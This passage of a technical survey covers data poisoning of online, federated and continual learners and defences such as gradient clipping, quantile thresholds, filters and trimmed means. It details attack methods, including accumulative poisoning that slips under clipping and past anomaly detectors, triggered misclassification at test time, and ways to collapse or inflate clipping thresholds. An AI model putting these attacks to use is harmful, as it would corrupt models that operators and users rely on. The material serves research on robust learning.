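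With the largest alterations tested, a poisoned trigger batch alone reduced accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, from 83.4% to 80.5%. After an accumulative phase, the drop was 11.0 points, from 81.2% to 70.1%. It reached 12.0 points when the researchers also raised the learner's momentum, a setting that carries part of each update over to the next. An attacker who controls only data could not change this setting. In another test, accuracy fell by about 12 points when the attacker altered every image in a batch and by about 6 when it altered one in ten.

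### Accumulative attacks against clipping and anomaly detection

The strongest results come from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices send model updates to a central server. The attacker alters these updates directly, so they don't have to be updates that real images could produce. As a defence, the server clipped any update longer than a threshold τ, shortening it to that length. The table compares accuracy after one poisoned batch with accuracy after 1,000 accumulative steps and a clean trigger batch.

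| Clipping threshold τ | Poisoned batch only | Accumulative phase and clean trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 83.1% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |

Without clipping, one huge update can reduce the model to guessing. A clipping threshold of 10 prevents most of that damage but hardly weakens the accumulative attack, which took accuracy from 82.1% to 27.7% in one step. That attack uses many small updates, so it does not need a large one at the end. A threshold of 0.1 prevented most of the damage at this setting, although a more aggressive version of the attack still lowered accuracy to 76.6%.

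The attack needs fewer accumulative steps if the attacker also poisons the trigger. The model's accuracy was 34% after 200 steps with a poisoned trigger, compared with 42% after 500 steps with a clean one.

Pang and colleagues also tested the altered images from the online simulation against four anomaly detectors. The detectors scored them as less unusual than images from an ordinary poisoning attack of the same strength. The researchers graph these results but do not state how many poisoned images each detector would catch at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

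The accumulative phase followed 40 clean passes through the data and lasted two passes, so at most 4.8% of all samples were poisoned. But the attacker controlled every sample during those two passes. The attack also needs access to the current model and some control over which batch arrives as the trigger. In the federated simulation, an attacker who controls only some of the devices cancels out the honest updates, which requires knowing them.

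### Recent attacks on models that keep learning

Researchers have since applied these ideas to other kinds of continual updating. In continual learning, a model trains on a sequence of tasks, each with its own dataset, and should not forget the earlier ones.

*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can do considerable damage without any planning. The attacker sees the data of only one task and has no access to the model. It applies an ordinary image distortion, such as blur, to either every image in the task or only the images in half of the classes, and leaves the labels correct. In the second version, the model learns to tell classes apart by the distortion instead of by what the images show.

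Two attacks on Learning without Forgetting, a standard method, each altered a tenth of all training images. On CIFAR-100, distorting the images in one whole task reduced final accuracy over all tasks from 48.8% to 39.1%. On CIFAR-10, distorting half of the classes in one task reduced final accuracy from 60.5% to 46.0%. Accuracy fell on tasks before and after the poisoned one. When the model instead trained on all classes together, the same distortions hardly affected the other classes.

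The attack works only if the poison is concentrated. On CIFAR-100, distorting all the images in half of a task's classes (5% of the whole dataset) was much more effective than distorting 80% of those images (4%). Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard continual-learning method, lost only one to three points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, though it started at just 33.9%. Methods that store old clean images and reuse them were also less vulnerable.

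*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) considers a stronger attacker that knows the current model and the data of the current task. The learner limits forgetting by penalising large changes to its parameters. The attacker calculates how small changes in the data would alter the trained model and, through it, the loss on all tasks so far. It then uses its whole budget for that task to change the data in the direction that affects this loss most.

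Hu and Duan prove that no penalty of this kind can guarantee convergence to the right model if the attacker poisons a fixed share of the tasks and can shift the data systematically. The learner cannot distinguish such a shift from a real change between tasks. Random-looking noise that averages to zero also rules out the guarantee if its size grows without limit as tasks accumulate. The learner can still converge if the noise is bounded or the attacker poisons only a limited number of tasks. In an experiment with ten poisoned tasks out of 100, the attack slowed learning, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed stable enough that an operator watching it could have missed the poison.

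In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts to new conditions while in use, without any labels, for example by changing its parameters until its predictions on recent inputs become more confident. Anyone who can submit an input can therefore influence the model. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which a few malicious inputs in a batch substantially reduced accuracy on the others. In one of these attacks, the attacker used a substitute model to create the poison, which also succeeded against several other adaptation methods.

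Those earlier attacks mostly caused errors on all inputs or on a whole class, which an operator could notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that makes the model misclassify only inputs that carry a trigger, while its other predictions look normal. The result resembles a backdoor, but the attacker does not alter the original training data. The method prioritizes the trigger's success over stealth when the two conflict.

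Tests of defences often still use much simpler attacks. *Online AutoML* tests learners built from decision trees by flipping labels or adding noise in data streams from internet-connected devices. With adversarial training (training on manipulated examples), the best learner kept F1 scores, which combine missed detections and false alarms, of 0.904 under label flipping and 0.933 under noise at the highest poisoning rate tested. Neither attack responds to the learner's current state, so these scores do not show how well the defence would work against an attacker who plans.

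## Clipping: limiting how far one sample can move the model

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient that is longer than a threshold τ and leaves shorter ones unchanged:

clip(g, τ) = g × min(1, τ / ‖g‖)

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient g. With τ = 3, a gradient of length 12 shrinks to length 3 and keeps its direction. The learner then takes its usual step with the clipped gradient, so no sample can move the parameters by more than ητ. Unlike the centroid detector, which discards distant samples, a clipped learner learns from every sample.

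Engineers adopted clipping because occasional very large gradients made neural networks unstable in training, not to defend against attackers. *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees* (Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues, 2026) lists the language models GPT-3 and LLaMA among those trained with clipping.

### Clipping and Huber's loss

For a learner that estimates a mean, clipping changes the update rule to

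θ ← θ + η × clip(x − θ, τ)

This is ordinary online gradient descent with a different loss function. Instead of half the squared difference, the learner uses Huber's loss, which Peter Huber introduced in the same 1964 paper as his contamination model. For a difference u = x − θ, the loss is

- u²/2 if |u| is at most τ
- τ(|u| − τ/2) if |u| is larger

The loss grows quadratically near zero and linearly farther out. Its slope has size |u| in the quadratic part and τ in the linear part, matching the size of the clipped gradient in both parts.

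In linear regression, gradient clipping differs from ordinary Huber regression. The gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the input x, so its length is the size of the error times ‖x‖. *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) points out that clipping this gradient at τ amounts to using Huber's loss with a separate threshold of τ/‖x‖ for each sample. Clipping therefore limits the influence of both extreme labels and unusually long inputs. Ordinary Huber regression uses one threshold for all samples, which limits the influence of an extreme label, but an input 1,000 times as long as usual can still produce a gradient 1,000 times as long.

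### A clipped mean under a 5% attacker

Suppose the clean samples are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and an attacker supplies 5% of the stream. Without clipping, an attacker who always sends the number m moves the average estimate to 0.05m, and so can move it any distance by choosing a large enough m. With clipping, any poisoned sample at least τ above the estimate pushes it up by ητ. At τ = 3, a sample of one million therefore moves the estimate no further than a sample of 4, and an oblivious attacker who always sends a million does as much damage as one who watches the estimate.

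The estimate settles where the push from the poison equals the pull from the clean samples, as in the centroid attack. If τ is large enough to leave nearly all clean samples unclipped, this happens at

θ ≈ τ × ε / (1 − ε)

At τ = 3 the displacement is about 0.158.

A smaller threshold τ reduces the attacker's push proportionally, but it also clips many clean samples, which weakens their pull in the other direction. As τ approaches zero, almost every sample moves the estimate by the same small amount, up if the sample is above the estimate and down if it is below. The estimate therefore settles at the median of the stream, and the displacement falls to 0.066, the unavoidable error for Gaussian data at this attacker share.

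### What a small threshold costs

The table shows the displacement and two drawbacks of clipping for a learner with a step size of 0.05. The third column gives the approximate number of clean samples the learner needs to come within 1 of the new mean after the true mean jumps by 10. The last column gives the error without an attack when the clean data follow a skewed distribution, in this case an exponential with mean 1 and variance 1.

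| Threshold τ | Displacement by a 5% attacker | Samples needed after a jump of 10 | Error on skewed clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.066 | 1,800 | 0.305 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 190 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 0.110 | 100 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 0.158 | 70 | 0.019 |
| None | No limit | 45 | 0 |

The delay arises because each sample can move the estimate by at most ητ, which is 0.005 at τ = 0.1, however far away the new mean is. The same limit slows down a learner that starts far from the right answer. The designer can avoid part of the delay by raising the step size, because a small threshold also makes the estimate fluctuate less. With a step size of about 0.41, the clipped estimate fluctuates as much as the unclipped one and needs about 220 samples to adjust after the jump, still five times as many as the unclipped estimate needs.

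Clipping causes the error on skewed data by shortening the long tail more than the short one. The estimate settles between the median, which is 0.693 for this distribution, and the mean, and collecting more data does not remove the error.

An attacker can increase this error by pushing the estimate in the same direction. When an attacker who controls 5% of the stream pushes it down, the total error on the skewed data is 0.36 at τ = 0.1, 0.22 at τ = 1, 0.16 at τ = 2 and 0.18 at τ = 3. The smallest threshold, which is best for symmetric data, gives the largest error in this case.

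### A threshold that follows the gradients

A fixed threshold is hard to choose in advance, because gradients are usually long at the start of training and shorter near the best parameters. Merad and Gaïffas set it relative to the clean gradients instead. Their method is called quantile-clipped SGD, where SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the usual name for gradient descent on random samples. The update is

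θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × min(1, τ(θₜ) / ‖gₜ‖) × gₜ

The threshold τ(θₜ) is the p-th quantile of clean gradient lengths at the current parameters. With p = 0.9, nine out of ten clean gradients are shorter than the threshold. When the model is far from the best parameters, the threshold rises, so the learner can take long steps.

The learner sees a mixture of clean and poisoned gradients, and this restricts the choice of p to values between ε and 1 − ε. Suppose that the learner takes the p-th quantile of everything it receives:

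- If all the poisoned gradients are longer than the threshold, they take up none of the share p below it. The threshold is then the clean quantile at level p/(1 − ε).
- If all of them are shorter, they take up ε of that share. The threshold is then the clean quantile at level (p − ε)/(1 − ε).

When the attacker controls 5% of the stream and p = 0.5, the threshold stays between the 47.4% and 52.6% clean quantiles. At p = 0.95, the upper level reaches 100%, so the attacker can make the threshold arbitrarily large. At p = 0.05, the lower level reaches zero, so the attacker can make the threshold so small that the learner stops moving.

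### How much error remains

Merad and Gaïffas prove that the parameters settle into a steady state if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, with curvature between μ and L. The theorem also assumes that the distance between a clean gradient and the true gradient has a finite q-th moment (the average of its q-th power). The q-th root of this moment must be at most A times the distance from the current parameters to the best ones, plus a constant B.

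With p = 1 − ε, a sufficiently small step size and q of at least 2, the root-mean-square distance from the best parameters in the steady state is at most

6 B ε^(1−1/q) / κ

where

κ = (1 − ε)² μ − ε L − (2 − ε) ε^(1−1/q) A

must be positive. A similar result holds for q between 1 and 2, where the gradients have infinite variance.

The exponent shows how much the learner gains from well-behaved clean data. When the attacker controls 5% of the stream, ε^(1−1/q) is 0.37 for q = 1.5, 0.22 for q = 2 and 0.11 for q = 4. For q = 2 it equals √ε, which is the same order as the unavoidable error for data with bounded variance. For Gaussian gradients, the bound is of order ε √log(1/ε).

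The bound's constants are much looser than its exponent. For the Gaussian mean with ε = 5% and q = 2, the bound is about 1.6 standard deviations, but balancing the attacker's push against the clean samples' pull gives an actual displacement of about 0.11 at p = 0.95 and 0.071 at p = 0.5.

Because κ must be positive, the tolerable share depends on the problem's conditioning, the ratio of L to μ. If the scatter does not grow with distance (A = 0), the proof holds for a share of up to 38% when L equals μ, 8.4% when L is ten times μ, and about 1% when it is 100 times μ. A loss with a higher ratio is more vulnerable because the clean samples pull the model back only weakly along the loss's flattest direction.

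In regression, the scatter does grow with distance. With one Gaussian feature of variance 1, A is √2, and the limit falls from 38% to about 8%. The proof stops working above these limits, but the method may still work against larger shares in practice.

The theorem describes the typical error, but individual runs can be much worse. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, Merad and Gaïffas distribute the samples in turn among N separate learners and pick the one with the smallest median distance to the others. A confidence of 99% requires 74 learners, so each receives only one sample in 74.

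For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the proven guarantee is weaker. The model settles in a region where the true gradient is small, of order ε^(1−1/q), but this region may not be near the best parameters.

### The rolling quantile in practice

A real learner does not know the quantiles of the clean gradients, so Merad and Gaïffas estimate them from the stream:

1. Keep a buffer with the lengths of the last S gradients, filled at the start with a preset value.
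2. When a new gradient arrives, add its length to the buffer.
3. Use the length at position pS, counted from the shortest, as the threshold.
4. Take the clipped step and delete the oldest length.

The buffer stores only gradient lengths, so it needs little memory. Because some of those lengths come from poisoned gradients, the researchers advise keeping p below about 1 − 2ε. This limit follows because the upper level, p/(1 − ε), stays below 1 − ε as long as p is less than (1 − ε)², which is about 1 − 2ε when ε is small.

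They tested the method with S = 100 on artificial heavy-tailed data with 128 features, averaging over 100 runs. For linear regression, poison made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the stream. Some poisoned samples had inputs about 1,000 times as large as normal, and others followed a false model. Huber regression performed badly, as expected with poisoned inputs. Three constant thresholds gave meaningful estimates but slowed learning, and the final precision depended on the threshold. The rolling quantile was fast and accurate.

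In logistic regression, constant thresholds did better than in linear regression, although the higher ones sometimes led to poor convergence. No method came close to the true parameters. In tests with small neural networks on five real datasets, with 2% poison and p = 0.9, the loss fell more steadily with the rolling quantile than with constant thresholds. Training failed to converge with some of the constant thresholds.

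The poison in all these tests came from fixed distributions and consisted largely of huge outliers, which clipping handles most easily. None of it was adapted to the learner or aimed at the clipping threshold.

### Attacks on the threshold itself

The settings in these tests would have been open to such an attack. For linear regression with 10% poison, Merad and Gaïffas set p = 0.05, although their theorem requires p to be at least ε. The threshold was therefore the fifth-shortest of the last 100 gradient lengths. An attacker who knows the model can label an input exactly as the model predicts, which gives a gradient of zero. With a 10% share of the stream, at least five of the last 100 gradients would be zero about 98% of the time. The threshold would then be zero, and the model would stop updating.

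A high quantile has the opposite weakness when the buffer is short. With ε = 5%, p = 0.9 and S = 100, which just satisfies the advice to stay below 1 − 2ε, the buffer holds five poisoned lengths on average, but the number varies. If it reaches 11, the 90th-shortest length is poisoned and can be as large as the attacker likes. About once in 750 samples, a poisoned gradient arrives when the buffer is in this state, and the learner takes an enormous step. If the poison arrives at random, either a buffer of 1,000 or p = 0.5 with a buffer of 100 makes such steps extremely rare, but neither helps against a long enough burst of poisoned samples.

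*Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Cutkosky, 2025) treats the same problem for an attacker who corrupts at most k gradients. Many online methods that do not know the size of the largest clean gradient use the size of the largest gradient seen so far as the threshold. A single huge poisoned gradient then leaves the threshold too high for the rest of the stream.

Zhang and Cutkosky start with a low threshold instead and double it only after k + 1 gradients have exceeded it. At most k of these can be corrupted, so at least one clean gradient must have exceeded the threshold. The threshold therefore never rises far above the length of the longest clean gradient. The method requires k as an input, and it is slow when k is a fixed share of the stream. If an attacker controls 5% of a million samples, each doubling takes 50,001 gradients above the threshold.

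### Small pushes in one direction

Clipping limits the length of an update, but the attacker still controls the direction of poisoned updates. Near the best parameters, clean gradients point in different directions and nearly cancel, while poisoned gradients can all point the same way, so they add up. Accumulative poisoning, described in the previous section, exploits this with updates below the clipping threshold.

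The effect grows with the number of parameters. Suppose that a learner estimates the mean of Gaussian data with 100 components, each of variance 1. A clean sample typically lies about 10 from the mean, almost entirely at right angles to the attacker's chosen direction. If the learner clips such a sample to a small length τ, it pulls the estimate back by only about τ/10 for each unit of displacement, while a poisoned sample pushes with its full length τ. The two balance when

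ε = (1 − ε) θ / 10

For a 5% attacker this gives a displacement of about 0.53, even with a very small threshold. That is eight times the displacement for a single number and not much better than the centroid detector's 0.64. The unavoidable error of order ε does not grow with the number of components in this way. The constant B in Merad and Gaïffas's bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and they call this dependence poor.

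The update rule determines how far small gradients can move the model. Zhang and Cutkosky study learners that have no limit on their parameters and lengthen their steps exponentially to reach distant solutions quickly. In one experiment, the loss was |w − 1|, so the best value of w was 1 and every gradient had length 1. They reversed the sign of 20 consecutive gradients out of 400 (5%). The reversed gradients also had length 1, so clipping could not have shortened them without shortening the clean ones too. The learner still moved exponentially far from 1. Ordinary gradient descent with a constant step size η would have moved by at most 20η during the attack. Zhang and Cutkosky fix the faster learner by combining clipping with a penalty on large parameters.

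Clipping also gives limited protection against wrong labels. In the logistic update, a sample that the model confidently misclassifies produces nearly the full step, and clipping never reduces its influence below τ, however implausible the label. According to *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022), Menon and colleagues found in 2020 that gradient clipping alone does not make neural networks robust to wrong labels. They proposed a loss that flattens out when the model assigns a label very low probability, so that such samples produce small gradients. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) builds on this idea. A flattened loss reduces the influence of any sample that strongly contradicts the model, including samples that reflect genuine changes in the data.

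Limiting each sample's effect makes it possible to put a bound on the total damage. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) clips each component of every sample's gradient at a value c, so adding n arbitrary samples to a batch can change each component of the summed gradient by at most nc. The method propagates this bound through training to calculate a range that must contain the final parameters, whatever the added samples were.

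### Heavy tails without an attacker

Most theory of clipped SGD concerns heavy-tailed noise, where clean gradients are occasionally enormous by chance. If the noise has infinite variance, plain SGD can diverge where clipped SGD converges, according to the survey of earlier work in *Clipping Makes Distributed and Federated Asynchronous SGD Robust to Stragglers* (2026). But in experiments in *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (2025), plain SGD was much faster than clipped SGD under the heaviest noise tested, possibly because the untuned clipping threshold started too low. Under moderately heavy noise, clipped SGD overtook plain SGD after about 400 steps.

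Heavy-tailed noise is not chosen to mislead the model, so the clean gradients still point in the right direction when averaged over many samples, and the only lasting harm comes from clipping them. Nekrasova and colleagues prove that clipping at a fixed threshold τ leaves an error that more data cannot remove. For noise with finite variance, this error is proportional to 1/τ. They also prove that no choice of step sizes fixed in advance can avoid this error in the worst case.

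The noise in the main experiment was skewed and had infinite variance. With fixed clipping thresholds of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 4, the error levelled off, and it levelled off lower when the threshold was higher. When the threshold increased with the length of the run, the error was still falling after a million samples.

A rising threshold is the wrong remedy against an attacker, because the displacement an attacker can cause grows in proportion to τ. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay* (Jiang, Bai and Li, 2026) gives settings for noise alone and for noise with an attacker. For noise alone, with a million samples and 99% confidence, the prescribed threshold is at least 387σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the gradients. If an attacker may also replace 5% of the gradients, the part of the formula that depends on noise falls to about 4.5σ. In the example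 of the Gaussian mean, a threshold of 387 would let a 5% attacker move the estimate by about 20 standard deviations.

The same conflict appears in contextual bandits, learners that choose among options and observe only the chosen option's reward. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) starts from methods that use Huber's loss to handle heavy-tailed rewards. It has to redesign their thresholds and weights to withstand corrupted rewards as well, and it gives less weight to rounds where corruption could be large.

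### A guarantee against chosen replacements

Jiang and colleagues let the attacker inspect each clean gradient before deciding whether to replace it, and the attacker can replace at most K gradients in T steps. This attacker is stronger than Merad and Gaïffas's, whose poison arrives at random. The learner knows K and an upper bound R on the distance from its starting parameters to the best ones. It keeps the clipping threshold fixed and decreases the step size linearly towards zero.

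The protection comes from the step size. It is so small that K clipped updates together cannot move the model by more than R/128, whichever steps the attacker chooses. For a convex loss with curvature at most L and noise with finite variance, the final model's excess loss is, with high probability, at most of order

L R² ε + σ R √ε

when K = εT and the stream is long. Jiang and colleagues also prove that, unless σ is very large, no algorithm can avoid an error of order σR√ε against this attacker.

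The guarantee has little practical value when the attacker controls a few per cent of the stream. Its first term has a constant of 1,024, while the excess loss of the starting model is at most LR²/2. The bound therefore guarantees no improvement on the starting model once the attacker's share exceeds about 0.05%. At a share of 5%, the prescribed steps are so short that all of them together, clean and poisoned, could move the model by at most 8% of R.

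## Filtering and trimming: refusing suspicious samples

A filter discards a suspicious sample entirely, whereas clipping still lets the learner take a short step for it. The simplest filters apply a fixed rule to each sample as it arrives, such as "discard any input longer than 10". This needs almost no memory, but someone has to choose the limit in advance. With trimming, the learner ranks a batch or window of recent samples and drops the most extreme. Trimming adapts to the data, though it drops the same number of samples whether or not an attacker is present.

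### Three fixed filters

Wang and colleagues analyse filters for a linear classifier that learns by online gradient descent. Each filter has a feasible set, the set of samples it lets through, and the attacker knows this set. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average inputs of the positive and negative classes, computed from a clean dataset before learning begins. For an input x with label y, the filters work as follows:

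- The norm filter accepts the sample if ‖x‖ ≤ R, so it only limits the input's length.
- The centroid filter accepts it if ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r, so the input must lie close to the average of the class that its label names.
- The slab filter accepts it if |(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)| ≤ h. It measures the distance to the class average only along the line that joins the two averages, and ignores all other directions.

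The centroid and slab filters also enforce the norm limit R.

To test these filters, Wang and colleagues use what they call the simplistic attack. The attacker has a target model θ* and sends its samples after the clean stream has ended:

1. Draw a line from the current model θ to the target θ*.
2. Send an input that points along this line, with the label +1. If an input within the limits can bring the model exactly to the target, send that one.
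3. If the filter would refuse the sample, change its length or send its mirror image, −x with the label −1, which produces the same update.
4. Repeat until the model is close enough to the target.

The norm filter never stops this attack. Each poisoned sample removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, so the number of samples the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. If each one removes 5%, less than 1% of the original distance remains after 90 samples and less than 0.1% after 135. A smaller R slows the attack roughly in proportion, but it also makes the filter refuse more clean samples.

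### Why short samples matter

Each update adds a positive multiple of the product yx to the weights, so the geometry of the permitted products determines what the attacker can achieve.

If all permitted products lie on one side of a plane through the origin, so does any sum of positive multiples of them. If reaching the target requires a total change on the other side, no number of poisoned samples is enough.

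A classifier with one feature shows how a filter can achieve this. If the class averages are 2 and −2 and the filter accepts inputs within 1.5 of the average for their label, accepted positive samples lie between 0.5 and 3.5, and accepted negative ones between −3.5 and −0.5. The product yx is positive in both cases, so every accepted sample raises the weight and the attacker cannot reverse it. With a limit of 2.5, the filter would also accept a sample at −0.5 labeled positive, which lowers the weight.

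The simplistic attack works quickly when the feasible set contains short samples in the right direction, because the attacker needs shorter and shorter samples as the model approaches the target. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a single weight is 0.5, the target is 1 and the step size is 1. A positive sample of about 1.63 reaches the target in one step. If the filter accepts only samples of exactly 10, each one barely moves the weight, because the model already classifies it correctly by a wide margin. They prove that the attacker needs at least 8 of these samples, but under the update rule the attacker needs more than 200. If the filter accepts only samples of 20, the attacker needs about 1.2 million. If it accepts only samples of 2.5, the first step overshoots to 1.058 and later ones push the weight further away, so the attacker never reaches the target.

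The centroid filter allows a fast attack whenever its radius r is larger than the distance from the origin to either class average. This is hard to avoid in high dimensions, because clean samples differ from their class average in many directions unrelated to the label, and a radius that keeps most of them has to be large. The slab filter ignores those directions and can set a tight limit along the direction that separates the classes.

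The slab filter protects the model only along the line between the class averages. The attacks it makes impossible are those whose targets require the model to move backwards along it. An attacker may still be able to change other weights, for instance to plant a backdoor, with inputs that look ordinary along this line. Wang and colleagues leave backdoors and targeted attacks to future work.

### Tests with poison in 10% of the stream

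Wang and colleagues tested the filters on four datasets: breast cancer diagnoses with 9 features, film reviews with 100, and two image sets with 784 features each, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and the other of bags and sandals.

In one series of tests, the attacker tried to reverse the final model and sent all its samples at the end. Its share of the stream was about 17% for the cancer data, 2% for the reviews and 1% for the images. The norm filter was the weakest. The slab filter could make the attack impossible even with a limit loose enough to keep 70–80% of the clean samples. The theory predicted the general pattern but not always the exact limit at which attacks began to succeed. Some attacks that should have worked in theory were too slow for the number of samples available, but succeeded with a larger step size.

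The other series of experiments is closer to the case where the attacker controls a fixed share of the stream, because poison arrived at a random tenth of the positions. The attacker chose each poisoned sample after seeing the current model. The streams had 400 samples for the cancer data and 1,000 for each of the other datasets. Wang and colleagues set the limits to keep 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of the clean data, and counted the learner's errors on clean samples throughout the stream.

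The slab filter did best on all four datasets and the norm filter worst. The centroid filter beat the norm filter on three datasets but not on the film reviews. Errors were usually lowest when a filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean samples. Tighter limits slowed learning, and looser ones let the attacker move the model quickly. The slab filter still kept the error rate low when the attacker's share of the stream was doubled to 20%.

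The attack's success varied as much across datasets as across filters. The cancer data were the hardest to attack because a few clean samples quickly repaired any damage. On the film reviews, with a weak filter, the attacker caused an average of more than one error per sample it sent.

### Two tasks with the same filter and share

Wang and colleagues explain this difference with two artificial tasks. Both use the norm filter with R = 1, a step size of 1 and one poisoned sample for every ten clean ones.

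In the easy task, the input is 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. Every clean sample raises the single weight and every poisoned one lowers it. One poisoned sample can bring a non-negative weight no lower than −0.5, and the next clean sample makes it positive again. The attacker therefore causes at most one error per poisoned sample, which amounts to errors on at most 10% of the clean samples.

In the hard task, there are 10,000 features. Each clean input is 1 or −1 in one randomly chosen feature and 0 in all others, and the label is again the sign. A clean sample therefore affects only one weight. A poisoned sample can lower 1,000 weights at once by having the value −1/√1000 in each of 1,000 features, which gives it a length of 1. Each poisoned sample reduces the sum of the weights by at least 15.8, while the ten clean samples before it add at most 5.2. With probability above 99%, the learner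 misclassifies at least half of the first million clean samples.

A slab filter would stop this attack without discarding any clean data, because every clean sample in the task has a slab score of exactly 0, while the poisoned ones score about 0.0065. To get past a very tight slab, the attacker would have to raise some weights to balance the ones it lowers.

### The trimmed mean

The trimmed mean of N numbers is their average after dropping the γN largest and the γN smallest, where γ is the trimming level. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000, dropping one at each end gives an average of 3, while the plain average is 202.

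Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, analyse a variant that splits the data into two halves of N numbers each. The learner sorts one half to find a lower and an upper cutoff. In the other half, it moves every number outside the cutoffs to the nearest cutoff, and then takes the average. The attacker sees all the data and may replace any share ε of it. If the clean data have standard deviation σ, the error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

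σ (√ε + √(log(1/δ) / N))

More data shrink the second term but not the first. To see where the √ε term comes from, take σ = 1. At most a share ε of the clean numbers can lie further than 1/√ε from the mean, so suitable cutoffs lie within that distance. The poison makes up a share ε of the data and can therefore move the average by at most ε × 1/√ε = √ε. Trimming genuine extreme values adds an error of the same order. No estimator can do better than order √ε for data with bounded variance. If extreme values are as rare as in Gaussian data, the error of the trimmed mean falls to order ε√log(1/ε).

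The proof requires heavy trimming, with

γ = 8ε + 12 ln(4/δ) / N

For a 5% attacker, the first term alone puts the cutoffs at the 40th and 60th percentiles. At shares above 6.25%, the cutoffs would cross. The error is guaranteed to be at most 10σ√γ, which is more than six standard deviations for a 5% attacker. The table below shows that a plain trimmed mean on Gaussian data moves far less than this.

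### Why trimming needs a margin

If poison arrives at random and ε = 5%, a window of 100 samples contains five poisoned ones on average, but about 38% of windows contain more than five. In those windows, a learner that drops the five lowest and five highest values keeps at least one poisoned value if all the poisoned values lie at the same end. If that value is a million, it raises the average of the remaining 90 values by more than 11,000.

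The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of a margin. The displacement is for Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 1 and very large windows. The skewed data contain no poison and follow the exponential distribution with mean 1, as in the comparison of clipping thresholds.

| Trimmed at each end | Displacement by a 5% attacker | Error on skewed clean data | Windows of 100 with more poison than the learner trims at one end |
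|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.113 | 0.112 | 38% |
| 10% | 0.089 | 0.169 | 1.1% |
| 15% | 0.080 | 0.209 | 0.004% |
| 25% | 0.072 | 0.262 | Fewer than one in a billion |

Heavier trimming brings the estimate closer to the median, which limits the attacker but distorts the estimate for skewed data.

A learner that trims exactly the expected share of poison trims too little in about half of all large windows. It has to trim more than that share, but the extra margin can be smaller when the window is larger. To keep the chance of too much poison below one in a thousand, the learner has to trim 13% at each end of a window of 100, but only about 7% at each end of a window of 1,000. The window must also be long enough to contain clean samples during a burst of poison, because if the attacker fills most of the window, trimming may remove the clean values instead.

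### Batching in Q-learning

Trimming requires several samples of the same quantity, but an online learner normally updates on one sample at a time. Work on Q-learning shows two ways to combine trimming with online learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an entry for each pair of a situation, or state, and an action. The entry estimates the total future reward of taking that action in that state, with later rewards counting less. After each action, the program observes a reward and the next state, then updates one entry.

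Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, study an attacker who has probability ε of replacing each reward with an arbitrary number. Their program stores every reward it receives for each state and action. At each visit, it uses the trimmed mean of these rewards instead of the latest one. Trimming can still fail in rare cases, so the program uses zero if the trimmed mean exceeds a threshold that tightens with experience.

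The error that remains after a long run is at most of order

σ √ε × H / v

where σ bounds the standard deviation of the clean rewards. H is the horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter, and v is the share of time that the program spends on its least-visited combination of state and action. Maity and Mitra also prove that no program can guarantee an error below the order of σ√ε × H. If the rarest combination comes up 1% of the time, the two bounds differ by a factor of 100.

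A later paper, Maity and Mitra's *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), closes this gap. Their method divides the stream into long batches and updates the table only once per batch, using the trimmed means of that batch's rewards. The lasting error is then of order σ√ε × H, with no penalty for rare combinations. They attribute the improvement to the lower random variation of each update.

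The tradeoff is that the program rarely updates. For a million steps and a horizon of 2, the prescribed settings give 56 updates, about one every 17,900 steps. Rare combinations still matter, because each batch must be long enough to include many visits to each of them.

The attacker in this paper can also falsify the next state, which makes the program read the wrong table entry. Because all entries lie within a known range, the program can use fixed cutoffs, and the resulting error grows with ε instead of √ε.

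To allow for the random amount of poison, Maity and Mitra replace ε in the trimming formula with 1.5ε plus a term that shrinks as the batch grows. The formula then trims at least a fraction 12ε of the samples at each end, so the cutoffs cross if the poisoned share exceeds about 4.2%. In simulations with shares of 0.1% to 1% and false rewards of minus one million, ordinary Q-learning produced badly wrong values, while the batched program settled near the correct ones. The batched program also settled near the correct values with a share of 20%, far above the formula's limit.

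If clean rewards contain no randomness, a simpler method, taking the median, removes the error completely. Every clean reward for a given state and action is then the same number, and Maity and Mitra point out that the median of the stored rewards equals that number as long as most of them are clean.

### Poison that looks ordinary in every feature

A learner can trim each feature separately, but the total error grows with the number of features. Suppose the clean data are Gaussian with 100 features, each with variance 1, and an attacker who controls 5% of the stream sends samples that are huge in every feature. With 10% trimming, the estimate of each feature's mean is off by 0.089, so the total error is √100 times as large, or 0.89. Even taking the median of each feature gives a total error of 0.66, although the unavoidable error does not grow with the number of features.

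Discarding samples far from the mean helps only a little. Clean samples typically lie about 10 from the mean, so the attacker can place all its poison at one point at that distance, with a value of 1 in every feature. Neither the distance nor any single feature looks unusual, but the poison moves the average by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

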